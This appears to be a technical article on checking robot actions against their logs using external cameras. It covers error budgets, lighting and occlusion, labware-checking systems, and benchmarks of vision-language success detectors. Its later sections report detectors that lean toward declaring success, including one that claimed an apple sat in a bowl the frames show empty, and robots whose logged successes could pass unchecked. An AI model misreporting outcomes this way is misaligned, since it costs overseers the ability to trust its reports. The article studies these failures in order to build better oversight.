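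The team's best method found the direction of travel to within 20 degrees in about half of the real images of parallel lines in one plane, and to within 40 degrees in 80% of them. This is too inaccurate for checking a robot's path. The method also doesn't give speed in metres per second, because the scene's size is unknown.

Part of a very fast machine can appear several times in one rolling-shutter picture. Hahn, Kohn and colleagues explain in *Order-One Rolling Shutter Cameras* (2024) that this can happen when the camera moves. If the camera is fixed 1.5 m away, part of the object would have to move down the image faster than the camera reads the rows, which requires a speed of about 58 m/s. No laboratory arm moves that fast, but the rim of a centrifuge rotor with a 100 mm radius does at 6,000 revolutions per minute. A count of tubes or blades from such a picture could be wrong.

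### When shape and motion look the same

With a rolling shutter, a rectangular plate moving sideways can produce the same skewed outline as a slightly slanted plate standing still. Software can tell them apart if it has the plate's dimensions, but a single image may not be enough if the shape is unknown.

More images don't necessarily help if their rows are all read in the same direction in space. Ito and Okatani (2016), in *Self-calibration-based Approach to Critical Motion Sequences of Rolling-shutter Structure from Motion*, describe an earlier proof by Albl and colleagues that such images can also be explained by a false scene in which the cameras and all the objects lie in a single plane. *RSL-BA* (2024), a paper on reconstruction from lines, notes that this flattened scene can have a reprojection error of zero, so the usual measure of fit doesn't reveal the problem. *RSL-BA* rules out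 the flattened scene by also comparing the directions of curves in the image with those the reconstruction predicts.

Mounting cameras so that they read the scene in different directions also helps. A second camera mounted upside down reads the scene from bottom to top. Once its picture is turned upright, a plate moving right will lean in opposite directions in the two pictures, while a plate that really is slanted will lean the same way in both.

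*Same Measurements, Different Velocity Risk* (Tian, Liu and Ma, 2026) analyses speed estimates from four moving cameras, two calibrated and two with unknown positions and clocks. Unknown exposure times can hide a change in speed, because small changes in the assumed motion, camera positions and scene can compensate for it. When the two uncalibrated cameras read out their images in the same direction, the worst-case squared speed error falls at best in proportion to the image noise. When they read out in opposite directions, it falls with the square of the noise, which is much faster once the noise is small.

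This result applies to a narrow range of camera arrangements and motions, and according to the paper, other mounting positions can make both designs work well. In 32 simulated scenes, reversing one camera reduced the typical speed error from 0.22 to 0.16 m/s. Most of the ambiguity disappears anyway when the plate's size is known and the cameras are fixed at surveyed positions, but turning the second camera upside down is still an easy precaution.

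### One tolerance and three verdicts

To decide how large a disagreement between the video and the log must be to count as significant, a checker has to add up the errors. The table shows this sum for the plate, in millimetres along its direction of travel. The calibration figure is the shift caused by a 0.21-degree error in the camera's orientation.

| Source of error | Moving, times uncorrected | Moving, times corrected | At rest |
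|---|---|---|---|
| Camera calibration | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Finding the plate in the image (1 pixel) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Clocks and delays (50 ms, or 5 ms after correction) | 25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Not knowing which part of an 8 ms exposure the timestamp refers to | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rolling shutter | up to 10 | about 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 9.1 | 6.6 |

Simple addition is safer here than taking the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which would reduce the middle total to 6.1 mm. Engineers often use that method, and it is reasonable for unrelated errors that vary randomly, but a calibration error stays the same from frame to frame, so averaging many frames doesn't reduce it. The 5.5 mm is also only a typical value, so a real installation should use a measured upper limit, such as the one that covers 99.7% of test errors.

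Let d be the measured disagreement, U the total uncertainty from the table, and A the largest disagreement that the task allows. The verdict is then:

- **Match** if d + U is no more than A. The true disagreement is acceptable even if the measurement is off by the full U.
- **Mismatch** if d − U is more than A. The true disagreement is too large even after allowing for the full U.
- **Undecided** in all other cases.

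The same rule applies to a claim about the final position, with d as the plate's measured distance from the centre of the slot.

| Claim | A | U | Match if d is at most | Mismatch if d is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plate is in slot 3 | 75 mm | 6.6 mm | 68 mm | 82 mm |
| The moving plate stayed within 20 mm of its logged path, times corrected | 20 mm | 9.1 mm | 11 mm | 29 mm |
| The same claim, times uncorrected | 20 mm | 44 mm | Never | 64 mm |
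| The plate is within 5 mm of the slot's centre, using room coordinates | 5 mm | 6.6 mm | Never | 12 mm |
| The same claim, using marks beside the slot | 5 mm | 2.2 mm | 2.8 mm | 7.2 mm |

When U is larger than A, the camera can reveal a large error but cannot confirm that the claim is true. Better clocks fix this for the path. Measuring the plate against marks in the same image fixes it for the final position, leaving about one pixel of error each for the plate and the marks.

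The same rule applies to times. Suppose the last frame with the plate moving is from 12.380 s and the first with it at rest is from 12.413 s. The best estimate of when the plate stopped is the midpoint, with an uncertainty of about 17 ms. Adding 5 ms for the clocks gives U = 22 ms. If the log's placement time has to be right to within 50 ms, a disagreement of up to 28 ms is a match and one of more than 72 ms is a mismatch. If it has to be right to within 10 ms, this camera can't confirm it, because U is larger than 10 ms.

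## Lighting, reflections and blocked views

The error estimates for the plate apply only if software can locate it in the image to within one pixel. Poor light, a reflection or an object in the way can leave the image without the detail needed to do this, however well engineers have calibrated and timed the camera.

### Too much light or too little

Ordinary video stores each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose these values rise in proportion to the light, and a tag's white squares measure 200 and its black squares 20. If a reflection adds 240 to both, the values would be 440 and 260, but the camera stores 255 for each and the tag disappears. If the lights go out and only 1% of the light remains, the values would be 2 and 0.2, a difference that the sensor's random noise can hide.

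Averaging many dark frames can recover some of the pattern because the noise differs from frame to frame, but this doesn't work for overexposed frames, since their pixels have the same value, 255, in every frame.

Automatic exposure helps only partly because it usually responds to the whole picture, so a bright bench can leave a small plate too dark. A fixed exposure keeps the timestamps consistent but can't adapt when somebody switches off a lamp.

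### Metal, clear plastic and liquid

Paper scatters light in all directions, so it looks much the same from every angle. Polished metal acts more like a mirror, so a bright spot appears wherever the surface reflects a lamp towards the camera. The spot moves when the lamp or the camera moves, and it can hide a real detail or look like one.

For *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025), Cao, Cheng and colleagues photographed 999 objects from 12 angles under 10 lighting arrangements. Some of the objects had deliberate defects, such as holes and scrapes. The team counted a defect as detectable if a trained model found it with reasonable confidence roughly where people had marked it. Only about 75% of the images of defects met this standard.

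Even on the images that passed, the best of five inspection programs scored 81.3%, compared with 99.6% on an older benchmark with one view and one lighting arrangement. The score is the chance that a program rates a random defective item as more suspicious than a random defect-free one, so guessing scores 50%.

Clear plastic and glass have almost no texture of their own. Their appearance depends heavily on the background and the lighting, as Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *TransGraspNet*. A clear lid may therefore be nearly invisible over one surface and obvious over another. Liquid in a clear well adds reflections and distortions.

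### Lamp flicker

Many mains-powered lamps brighten and dim with the current, too fast for people to notice. *BurstDeflicker* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can put dark bands across the picture from a rolling-shutter camera. When the exposure is short, each row catches only part of a pulse of light, and different rows catch different parts.

On 50 Hz mains, such lamps typically pulse 100 times a second. The camera in the plate example reads a frame in 20 ms, during which the lamp pulses twice, so the bands repeat every 540 rows. A tag in a dark band may be unreadable.

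An exposure that lasts a whole number of pulses gives every row of the image the same amount of light. Qu and colleagues used exposures of 1/1000 to 1/2000 of a second to capture the bands, and 1/50 or 1/60 of a second to remove them. During a 1/50-second exposure, the moving plate would blur across 10 mm.

The frame rate determines whether the bands move. With 60 Hz mains, the light pulses four times per frame at 30 frames per second, so the bands stay in almost the same rows and hide the same things in every frame. With 50 Hz mains, it pulses three and a third times per frame, and the bands shift by a third of their spacing each time.

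Software can brighten the dark bands. Qu and colleagues got better results from three frames than from one, because a row that is dark in one frame may be bright in the next. The method works poorly when none of the frames shows the missing part. A repaired area is partly the network's estimate, so a checker should keep the original frames and base its verdict on them.

### Blocked views

Occlusion means that one object hides another from the camera. If a camera looks down at an angle θ from the horizontal, an object of height h hides a strip of bench behind it with a length of

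h ÷ tan θ

When a camera points 30 degrees below horizontal, a rack 100 mm high hides 173 mm of the surface behind it, which is more than the 150 mm between neighbouring slots. At 60 degrees, the rack hides 58 mm. A camera directly overhead avoids this problem for standing objects, but a robot arm usually reaches in from above and blocks the view of the slot just as it sets the plate down.

A stationary rack hides the same area in every frame. When an arm blocks the view, the frames taken after it moves away show where the plate ended up, but not whether the plate hit something on the way.

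### Why more frames don't always help

A random error changes from frame to frame, while a systematic error stays the same as long as its cause does. If a measurement has a systematic error b and a random error of typical size σ in each frame, the typical error after averaging n frames is

√(b² + σ² ÷ n)

Suppose sensor noise randomly shifts the plate's measured edge, typically by 2 pixels, and a reflection along the edge shifts it by 3 pixels in the same direction in every frame. Averaging 25 frames reduces the typical error only from 3.6 pixels to 3.03. Without the reflection, it would fall from 2 pixels to 0.4. Because the 25 frames agree closely, the result looks far more accurate than it is.

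If a model is wrong in 15% of frames and its errors are unrelated, a majority vote over 25 frames is wrong about once in 60,000 votes. But a reflection that misleads the model in every frame makes the vote wrong too. The farm robot Agibot, which waits until several frames give the same result, has the same weakness.

### The Labware Setup Checker

Tests of the Labware Setup Checker, which Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers*, show the effect clearly. The UCLA team built it for the Opentrons Flex, a robot that transfers measured amounts of liquid between containers on its deck. People load the deck by hand, and the checker looks for labware (plates, racks and other containers) that is missing or in the wrong slot.

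It checks this setup before a run and does not check the robot's actions. The team left out frames recorded after the robot began to move, because its moving parts could block the view. The checker works in five steps:

1. A webcam costing about $60, on a $20 stand outside the robot, sends pictures to a browser application.
2. An image model segments each picture, which means that it outlines the 14 visible regions of the deck.
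3. Software compares these regions with the deck's known layout and corrects any that the model assigned to the wrong slot.
4. A second model classifies the contents of each region as one of 17 types, including "empty".
5. Software compares the result with a library of protocols, which list the labware that each experiment needs, and marks each slot as correct, missing its labware, holding labware from another slot or holding something the protocol doesn't use.

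In the last step, the software chooses the protocol that best fits the deck, so a deck laid out correctly for the wrong experiment could pass unless the operator notices the protocol's name on the screen.

In a deployment that used an online server, the median time from capture to result was 4.24 seconds over 280 frames. That is fast enough for a deck that takes several minutes to load.

To test occlusion, the team placed four similar reservoirs (open containers for liquid) behind tall racks in all 24 possible orders and took 20 frames of each. The checker assigned all 14 regions to the correct slots in all 480 frames (6,720 assignments). It could therefore still locate the slots, but the paper does not report how often it identified the partly hidden reservoirs, which is the harder task. Because the 20 frames of each arrangement were consecutive, the test covers only 24 different scenes.

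A separate test kept one correctly loaded deck unchanged while the team tried three camera positions and two lighting conditions. Over 154 frames, 97.73% of the 2,156 slot classifications matched the protocol. The 49 errors were distributed as follows:

| Camera position | Direct light on the deck | Room light only |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Metal block in slot D1 wrong in 25 of 25 frames | No errors |
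| Left corner | No errors | Tip rack in slot B3 wrong in 22 of 26 frames, D1 wrong in one |
| Right corner | No errors | Slot D4 wrong in one frame |

Two of the six combinations produced 48 of the 49 errors, and 47 of those 48 were instances of just two mistakes. The same labware was identified correctly from other views, and Qiu and colleagues consider the errors consistent with reflections that changed its visible texture. Taking more pictures from the middle position under direct light would have kept repeating the D1 mistake.

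This pattern does not show in the average accuracy, which was 97.68% under one lighting condition and 97.77% under the other and so makes lighting look unimportant. The overall figure is also calculated per slot, while an operator sees whole decks. About 31% of the frames contained at least one error, and in each of those the checker would have wrongly questioned a correct deck.

Voting across frames would have failed in another test too. While staff prepared a deck for a respiratory virus assay, the checker correctly identified the metal block in D1 in 14 frames but mistook it for a similar block in 15 others.

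These errors were false alarms, because the decks were correct. Qiu and colleagues recorded no genuine setup mistakes, so the share that the checker would catch is unknown. The closest evidence is a slot that the checker reported as empty for seven frames, until the operator filled it, and the paper's illustration of a deck with a tip rack in the wrong place. If the checker can confuse similar metal blocks, it may also pass a deck that holds the wrong one.

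### DeckCheck's stated limits

DeckCheck is a commercial system for Tecan's Fluent liquid handlers. Cameras inside the machine photograph the loaded deck, and the system compares the photos with a reference picture. Qiu and colleagues write that it compares only pixels, but *Digital support for lab techs helps them avoid mistakes* (2022), from CSEM, which developed DeckCheck, calls it a deep-learning system.

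Tecan's *Fluent Operating Manual* (2025) lists differences that DeckCheck may not highlight, including some types of pipette tip, missing tubes in partly filled racks, the shape of a plate's wells, some transparent lids, and plates turned by 180 degrees. A turned plate is a serious error because it puts the first sample where the last should be.

The manual also warns that an arm will generally block one camera if the picture is taken with the door open. A check takes about 12 to 20 seconds. The operator can compare the two pictures by eye and spot many of the differences the software misses. Some protocols offer a button to ignore a warning and continue.

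### Controlled light and polarising filters

The most direct remedy is to control the light. DeckCheck switches on a lamp at the back of the machine while it takes pictures. Taylor and Wilton, of Industrial Vision Systems in Oxford, describe a stricter arrangement for inspecting trays of medical wells. A steel shroud keeps room light away from the camera, and a red lamp below the tray moves in step with it.

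A shroud suits an inspection station but would get in the way of a robot arm. Lamps with a steady power supply are easier to add and prevent flicker, but they can still cause glare. Changes in lighting also cause problems in practice. Hamilton's *I Keep Getting Deck Scan Errors on my Microlab Prep*, a support page for another liquid handler, lists lighting as one thing to check.

If the scene stays still, the camera can take several pictures with different lamps on, but this works only if the software combines them well. When Cao and colleagues simply averaged the scores from many views and lightings, additional images helped less and less, and one program's score fell by 0.9 percentage points when the number of images rose from 48 to 72.

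A polarising filter passes light that vibrates in one direction. Light reflected at a slant from plastic, glass or water vibrates mostly in one direction, so a filter turned to block it removes much of the glare. The filter also blocks at least half of ordinary light, so the camera needs either brighter lamps or a longer exposure, which increases motion blur.

A polarising filter on the camera alone does little to reduce reflections from metal. Engineers can put a second filter over the lamp, at right angles to the first, but this blocks still more light and doesn't remove reflections of other lamps in the room. Some early programs for finding transparent objects also used polarisation. According to Hu and colleagues, such methods are of limited use in open laboratories because they need special equipment or strict lighting.

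### A second viewpoint

A majority vote among three cameras may be a cheaper remedy. In the table of the Labware Setup Checker's errors, no slot caused errors from more than one camera position under any one lighting condition, so a vote would have corrected all 49 errors. Two more webcams and stands would cost about $160, and they would also require installation and extra processing.

This was calculated after the fact, from one deck and one camera that the team moved around. With only two cameras, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which camera is right. Cameras that use the same image model can also mix up the same similar objects, and an arm directly over a slot may block every camera's view.

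*AI-driven visual monitoring of industrial assembly tasks* (Nardon, Messelodi and colleagues, 2025) presents ViMAT, a system that combines three cameras with depth sensors to follow people as they assemble parts. It detects parts separately in each view, converts the detections to positions in the room and merges those that overlap. It then works out which sequence of permitted steps best explains everything seen so far.

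Some camera views were much more useful than others. In a factory where workers reconfigured a hydraulic press, the best version's detection score was 79.4 out of 100 from one camera and 60.7 from another. When ViMAT tracked the steps of a LEGO assembly, 72.9% of the steps it reported were correct and it found 77.9% of the steps that actually occurred, compared with 43.1% and 43.7% in the factory.

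Three cameras did not solve the problem, and Nardon and colleagues did not test the system with only one camera, so the benefit of the other two is unknown. ViMAT also considers only valid sequences of steps, so it could interpret a wrong assembly as the nearest correct one. The paper leaves detecting departures from the procedure to future work.

A single camera could instead move when something blocks its view. In *Recovering the View* (2026), a second robot arm carries the camera. With deliberate obstructions, the system completed 22 of 30 manipulation attempts, compared with 13 for the best alternative. The camera also guides the working robot, so it isn't external. An external version would need a second arm, would have to determine the camera's new pose after each move, and would miss whatever happened while the camera was moving.

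### Depth sensors

A depth sensor measures shape, so it can distinguish opaque objects that look alike but differ in height, but it often fails on clear plastic. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) explains that glass reflects most of the sensor's infrared light away, so the surface looks like empty space except for small bright spots where it faces the sensor squarely.

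Missing readings at least show that something went wrong, but *When Depth Lies* (2026) warns that the sensor may instead report the distance to the surface behind a transparent object and produce a depth map that looks plausible. A clear plate in slot 3 could then look like an empty slot.

Software can estimate the missing depths from the colour image. On laboratory glassware, Hu and colleagues reduced the root-mean-square error from 25.4 to 18.1 mm. That may be accurate enough to guide a gripper to a beaker, but the error is still larger than the height of a standard sample plate, which is about 14 mm. To obtain correct depths for comparison, the team coated the glassware black. For a checker, using opaque labware or putting an opaque label on a clear plate would be simpler than estimating the depths.

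Mirror-like metal causes similar problems. In simulations for *Reflection-Robust 6DoF Object Tracking with Light Fields* (2026), an ordinary depth sensor's readings became unusable as surfaces grew more reflective. Light-field depth, calculated from many slightly different viewpoints, remained usable except on a cube with perfectly mirrored faces. *GlassFormer* (2026) adds a 60 GHz radar, which room lighting does not affect. The radar gives only a coarse location, which is more useful for finding a glass door than for checking a plate's position.

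### A verdict of "not visible"

When no view shows a slot, the correct verdict is "not visible", but the Labware Setup Checker has no such category. In two frames, it reported a deep-well plate in slot D4, which was empty and barely in view. The classifier had low confidence but had to assign one of its 17 types.

General-purpose AI models may guess even when they have the option not to. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, asked eight models about objects in simulated rooms. When less than 5% of an object was visible, and that was too little to answer the question, the models correctly chose "cannot determine" in only 8% to 64% of cases. GPT-4o did best on these questions but worst on those that could be answered from the picture. The leading models of late 2026 are newer and may do better.

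Prompting GPT-5-mini to assess visibility first raised its correct refusals from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. In a test with misleading perspective, adding a second image from another viewpoint raised correct answers about which object was larger from 25% to 51%. Adding a depth map of the original view raised them only to 33%, and also made answers that followed the misleading appearance more common.

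It is safer to check whether the camera can see a slot before using a model to identify what is in it. Engineers can put printed marks around each slot and have software return "not visible" if too few marks are readable or too many pixels have a value of 0 or 255. This test needs little computation and doesn't use the controller log. It can miss a reflection on the plate that leaves the surrounding marks clear.

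Each "not visible" verdict also takes time, because the robot must move its arm away or a person must look.

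## Judging from video whether a task succeeded

Software can measure where a plate is, but many results, such as whether a cable is clipped in or a towel is folded, are easier to judge by looking. People can't watch thousands of recordings, so developers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. A model that judges from a recording whether a robot achieved its task is called a success detector. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a robot's software uses this judgment to choose between retrying a failed step and moving on. The same kind of model can serve as an outside check if it uses video from an external camera and isn't the model operating the robot.

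### From frames to a probability

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a detector whose parameters anyone can download. The detector receives the task instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, then decides whether the robot had completed the instruction by the end of the attempt. A dropped object, a wrong placement or an unfinished attempt counts as a failure.

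The model doesn't write an explanation. Like any language model, it computes a score for each possible next word, and the software reads only two of these, z₁ for "true" and z₀ for "false". It converts them into a probability of success:

p = e^(z₁ ÷ T) ÷ (e^(z₁ ÷ T) + e^(z₀ ÷ T))

T is a setting called the temperature, which Chen fixed at 0.9 after trials on labelled recordings. The full formula also adds a constant to each score, but both are close to zero. If "true" scores 2 points higher than "false", the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 ÷ 0.9)), or about 90%. A higher temperature would bring this probability closer to 50%. The verdict is "success" if p is at least 50%. One verdict takes about a quarter of a second on a data-centre graphics processor, and a thousand verdicts cost about $0.19 in computing time.

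General-purpose chat models can do the same job by writing the probability as a number, which is how Chen tested several of them.

In a one-minute recording, ten frames are 6.7 seconds apart, so a robot could drop a plate and pick it up again without any frame showing the fall. Chen warns that the detector can miss brief contacts, spills and recoveries.

### False passes and false alarms

A success detector can make two mistakes. A false pass is a failed action that it judges successful, and a false alarm is a successful action that it judges failed. Plain accuracy mixes the two and depends on how many failures the test contains. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving failures and successes equal weight:

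balanced accuracy = (share of failures caught + share of successes recognised) ÷ 2

Guessing scores 0.50, and so does giving the same answer every time.

RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set with 960 failures and 244 successes. A program that always answered "failure" would score 79.7% on that set. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested the model on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source. The model identified all the failures but only two of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

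### FailBench

Most earlier tests of success detectors used recordings from a single project, with one robot, one camera arrangement and one way of producing failures. FailBench combines 2,197 attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. The people or simulators that produced the recordings also supplied the labels. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. In the rest, somebody staged the mistake or altered a recording afterwards.

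Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors. Six were general-purpose models, two were trained for robot work in general, and five were trained specifically to detect failures. Each received the instruction and either the video or still frames. The table shows some of the results. One source contains only failures, so the averages cover the other 13 sources.

| Detector | Type | Average balanced accuracy | On contact-rich assembly |
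|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Guardian | Specialist | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Specialist | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Specialist | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The best detector was wrong in about one of every four attempts. Its scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source of the recordings, so a good score on one set is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

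The assembly recordings show people remotely operating an arm to fit parts to a task board. No detector scored above 0.60, and with 13 detectors and only 124 clips, even that score may be partly luck. The clips are hard to judge because a failure can look almost the same as a success, as when a peg stops just short of its hole or a plate rests 1 mm too high on the rim of its slot. Four of FailBench's sources also recorded force or sound, which might reveal contact better, but the detectors received only images and text.

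### A bias towards success

To find out why detectors fail, Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the best of the models that reveal theirs. The model often noted something uncertain but still answered "success". In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. The model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. In another, some grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers in one camera's view, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and answered "success".

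More reasoning did not seem to help. Wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464. That may only mean that hard cases take longer, but it rules out too little reasoning as the main cause of the errors.

This evidence comes from one model and an informal reading of a small share of its errors. Some detectors lean the other way. RoboFAC-7B and another specialist, ViFailback-8B, answered "failure" to almost everything. For checking a robot's own report, though, a bias towards success does more harm, because the detector will miss failures that the robot logged as successes.

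Newer models can have a related problem. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge simulated attempts to put a cube on another cube or in a tray. An attempt counted as a failure if the gripper still held the cube. The team separately asked the models about details of the scene, including whether the gripper was still holding the cube. In a statistical analysis of the answers, reporting that it was had almost no bearing on the verdicts of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but counted heavily against success in Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts on the tray task.

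### Cropping helps a little, voting less

In many recordings, the detail that shows whether the task succeeded covers only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore added a step before the detector judges the recording. A model receives four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and draws a rectangle around the region that should show success or failure. Software crops the images from fixed cameras to that rectangle, and the detector judges the cropped recording as usual.

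When Gemini 3 Flash did both jobs, average balanced accuracy rose 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose about 11 points on one simulated source with a wide view and a small target, but fell 4 points or more on two other sources. On assembly, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

Cropping removes distractions but adds no detail. In a test with Gemma as the detector, blacking out everything outside the crop area worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped picture worked worse than leaving it small.

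A majority vote among the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much. Given the models' individual scores, a vote would reach about 0.82 if their errors were unrelated. Unrelated errors would also leave all three wrong on about 42 attempts, but all three were wrong on 134. The models make some of the same mistakes, as text judges from different companies do.

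### Why specialist training fails to transfer

Navasardyan and colleagues compared all five models trained on robot failures with the general models they started from, under identical conditions, and each specialist scored lower than its base model. The difference was at most 0.003 for Guardian and FailSense, which is effectively a tie, and 0.04 to 0.09 for the other three.

The way researchers obtain failures for training may be part of the reason. Robots in published datasets mostly succeed, and making them fail on purpose is slow and sometimes dangerous. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, instead constructed failures from successful recordings. In simulation, they changed one step so that the gripper stayed open, missed the object, took the wrong object or left the right one in the wrong place. With real recordings they couldn't change what the robot had done, and they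 considered image-editing models too unreliable physically. They used two substitutes:

- They kept the images and changed the instruction, so that a robot that had correctly moved a spoon now appeared to have failed to move a fork.
- They kept the instruction and replaced the final image with the first, so that nothing appeared to have happened.

These methods, together with constructed planning errors, produced a dataset of more than 36,000 examples. Guardian was trained on this dataset to compare images taken before and after each step and to write out its reasoning before answering. On three sets of real recordings outside its training data, its plain accuracy in judging completed actions was 0.86, 0.77 and 0.85, compared with 0.80, 0.77 and 0.79 for GPT-4o.

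Constructed failures can be too easy to recognise. If the first and last images are identical, a detector can find the failure without understanding the task. A robot that tried and failed usually leaves the scene slightly changed. An altered instruction teaches a model to notice when the object is wrong, which general models already do fairly well. Neither method produces a real recording of a grip that slipped or a peg that stopped short.

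FailBench supports part of this explanation. Guardian beat its base model by 0.29 on altered recordings of the kind it had trained on and by 0.16 on real attempts from its developers' laboratory. On the other 11 sources it averaged 0.596, compared with 0.639 for the base model. But the first two sources are also the only ones that supply before-and-after images instead of video, so Guardian's unfamiliarity with video may explain some of its lower average on the others.

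### RoboJev on familiar and unfamiliar robots

RoboJev shows the same limit with more varied training data. Chen trained it on 52,598 recorded attempts by many robots, including real failures, and ran the base model on the same test images.

The results include AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect ranking scores 1. Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the probability cutoff for calling an attempt a success.

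| Test | Attempts | RoboJev: balanced accuracy, AUROC | Base model: balanced accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm in the training data | 268 | 95.2%, 0.993 | 88.1%, 0.979 |
| Two SO-101 tasks left out of training (part of the 268) | 80 | 92.5%, 0.986 | 91.3%, 0.978 |
| Unseen laboratories and robots | 459 | 78.2%, 0.890 | 79.4%, 0.900 |

The 7-point gain on the familiar robot is much larger than chance would explain. Although the test attempts were new, most showed tasks the model had trained on, in the same physical setting. On the two new tasks the gain shrank to about one point, and on unfamiliar robots it became a small deficit. That deficit could be chance, so the training probably did little harm there, but it gave no measurable benefit.

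An operator with one robot in one workcell can still benefit from training a detector on recordings from that workcell. A supplier's figure of 95% may not hold there if the supplier measured it elsewhere.

### Results for newer models

FailBench, which appeared in September 2026, did not test the strongest general-purpose models then available. It did not include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Chen tested all three, but gave each only four frames from the main camera.

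| Model | SO-101 | Unseen laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

FailBench includes recordings from the same two collections, which allows a rough comparison. Its best detector scored 0.78 on the SO-101 recordings, far below the newer models, but FailBench used only attempts by the most successful of that collection's robot control programs, whose failures may be harder to spot. On the other collection, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83, higher than any of the newer models. FailBench had removed partial successes and one robot with a moving camera, and supplied the whole video instead of four frames. The newer models look better on some recordings, but these figures don't show that the transfer problem is solved. Neither study covers models released after October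 2026.

A person can't always tell from a video whether a task succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and that person couldn't tell in 65 of them. On the other 135, RoboJev and the four newer models were right 93% to 94% of the time. An operator who quotes such a figure should also report the share of videos it leaves out, which here was about a third.

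RoboJev would also be a less independent check on a robot operated by GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Those models labeled 10,216 of its training recordings, so it may have learned some of their mistakes.

### Score calibration

Score calibration means adjusting a model's confidence scores until they match how often the model is right. For example, if a detector gives each of a hundred attempts an 80% chance of success, about 80 of them should have succeeded. To measure the mismatch, Chen sorted the predictions into ten bands, compared the average prediction in each band with the actual share of successes, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. This calibration error was 0.032 on the SO-101 and 0.148 on unfamiliar robots. On the unfamiliar robots, RoboJev's probabilities were often too low, the opposite of the bias in Gemma's reasoning.

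Changing the temperature T can't correct such a bias, because it moves every probability towards or away from 50% but never across it. Correcting the bias requires adjusting the constants added to the two scores or using a different cut-off, and the right values depend on the robot and the camera.

RoboJev's AUROC of 0.890 means that it still usually scores successes above failures on a new robot, even when its percentages are wrong. An operator can therefore label some local recordings and use them to choose a new cut-off, without retraining the model. Until then, the operator can use a "95% likely" from a new workcell to rank recordings, but not as a probability.

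### Naming the moment of completion

Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, can give more than a yes-or-no verdict on whether a task succeeded. Google's developer documentation page *Video understanding* shows how to prompt the model for the time, in seconds, at which the task is successfully completed. The model should return "null" if the robot didn't complete the task. It can also place an attempt in one of five progress bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete.

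*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports 91.3% accuracy in finding the moment of completion, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. Accuracy is lower, at 57.4%, for choosing the right progress band.

An error of 0.96 seconds is longer than the plate takes to make its whole journey at full speed, so the model can't confirm a logged placement time to within 50 ms. It can find the few seconds of a long recording that are worth examining closely, and geometric measurement can then determine when the plate stopped moving.

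The suggested question has no separate answer for an attempt the camera couldn't see, so an operator should add one. Google DeepMind's official description of the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also tells users not to use it for safety-critical work.

### The same video and a different question

The wording of the instruction can change a model's verdict. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 real robot recordings and wrote roughly nine equivalent instructions for each. Models scored each attempt from 1 to 5. In one example, the score was 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

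The team counted how many recordings received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5). When the new wordings switched between describing the action and describing the desired result, this happened for 61% of recordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing individual words caused fewer reversals with GPT-5.1 (15%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (5%).

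RoboReward-8B, which did worse than its base model on FailBench, was much steadier here, at 11%. But the recordings came from a benchmark made by its developers, so this may be another case of a specialized model doing well on familiar material. Chen did not test RoboJev's sensitivity to wording.

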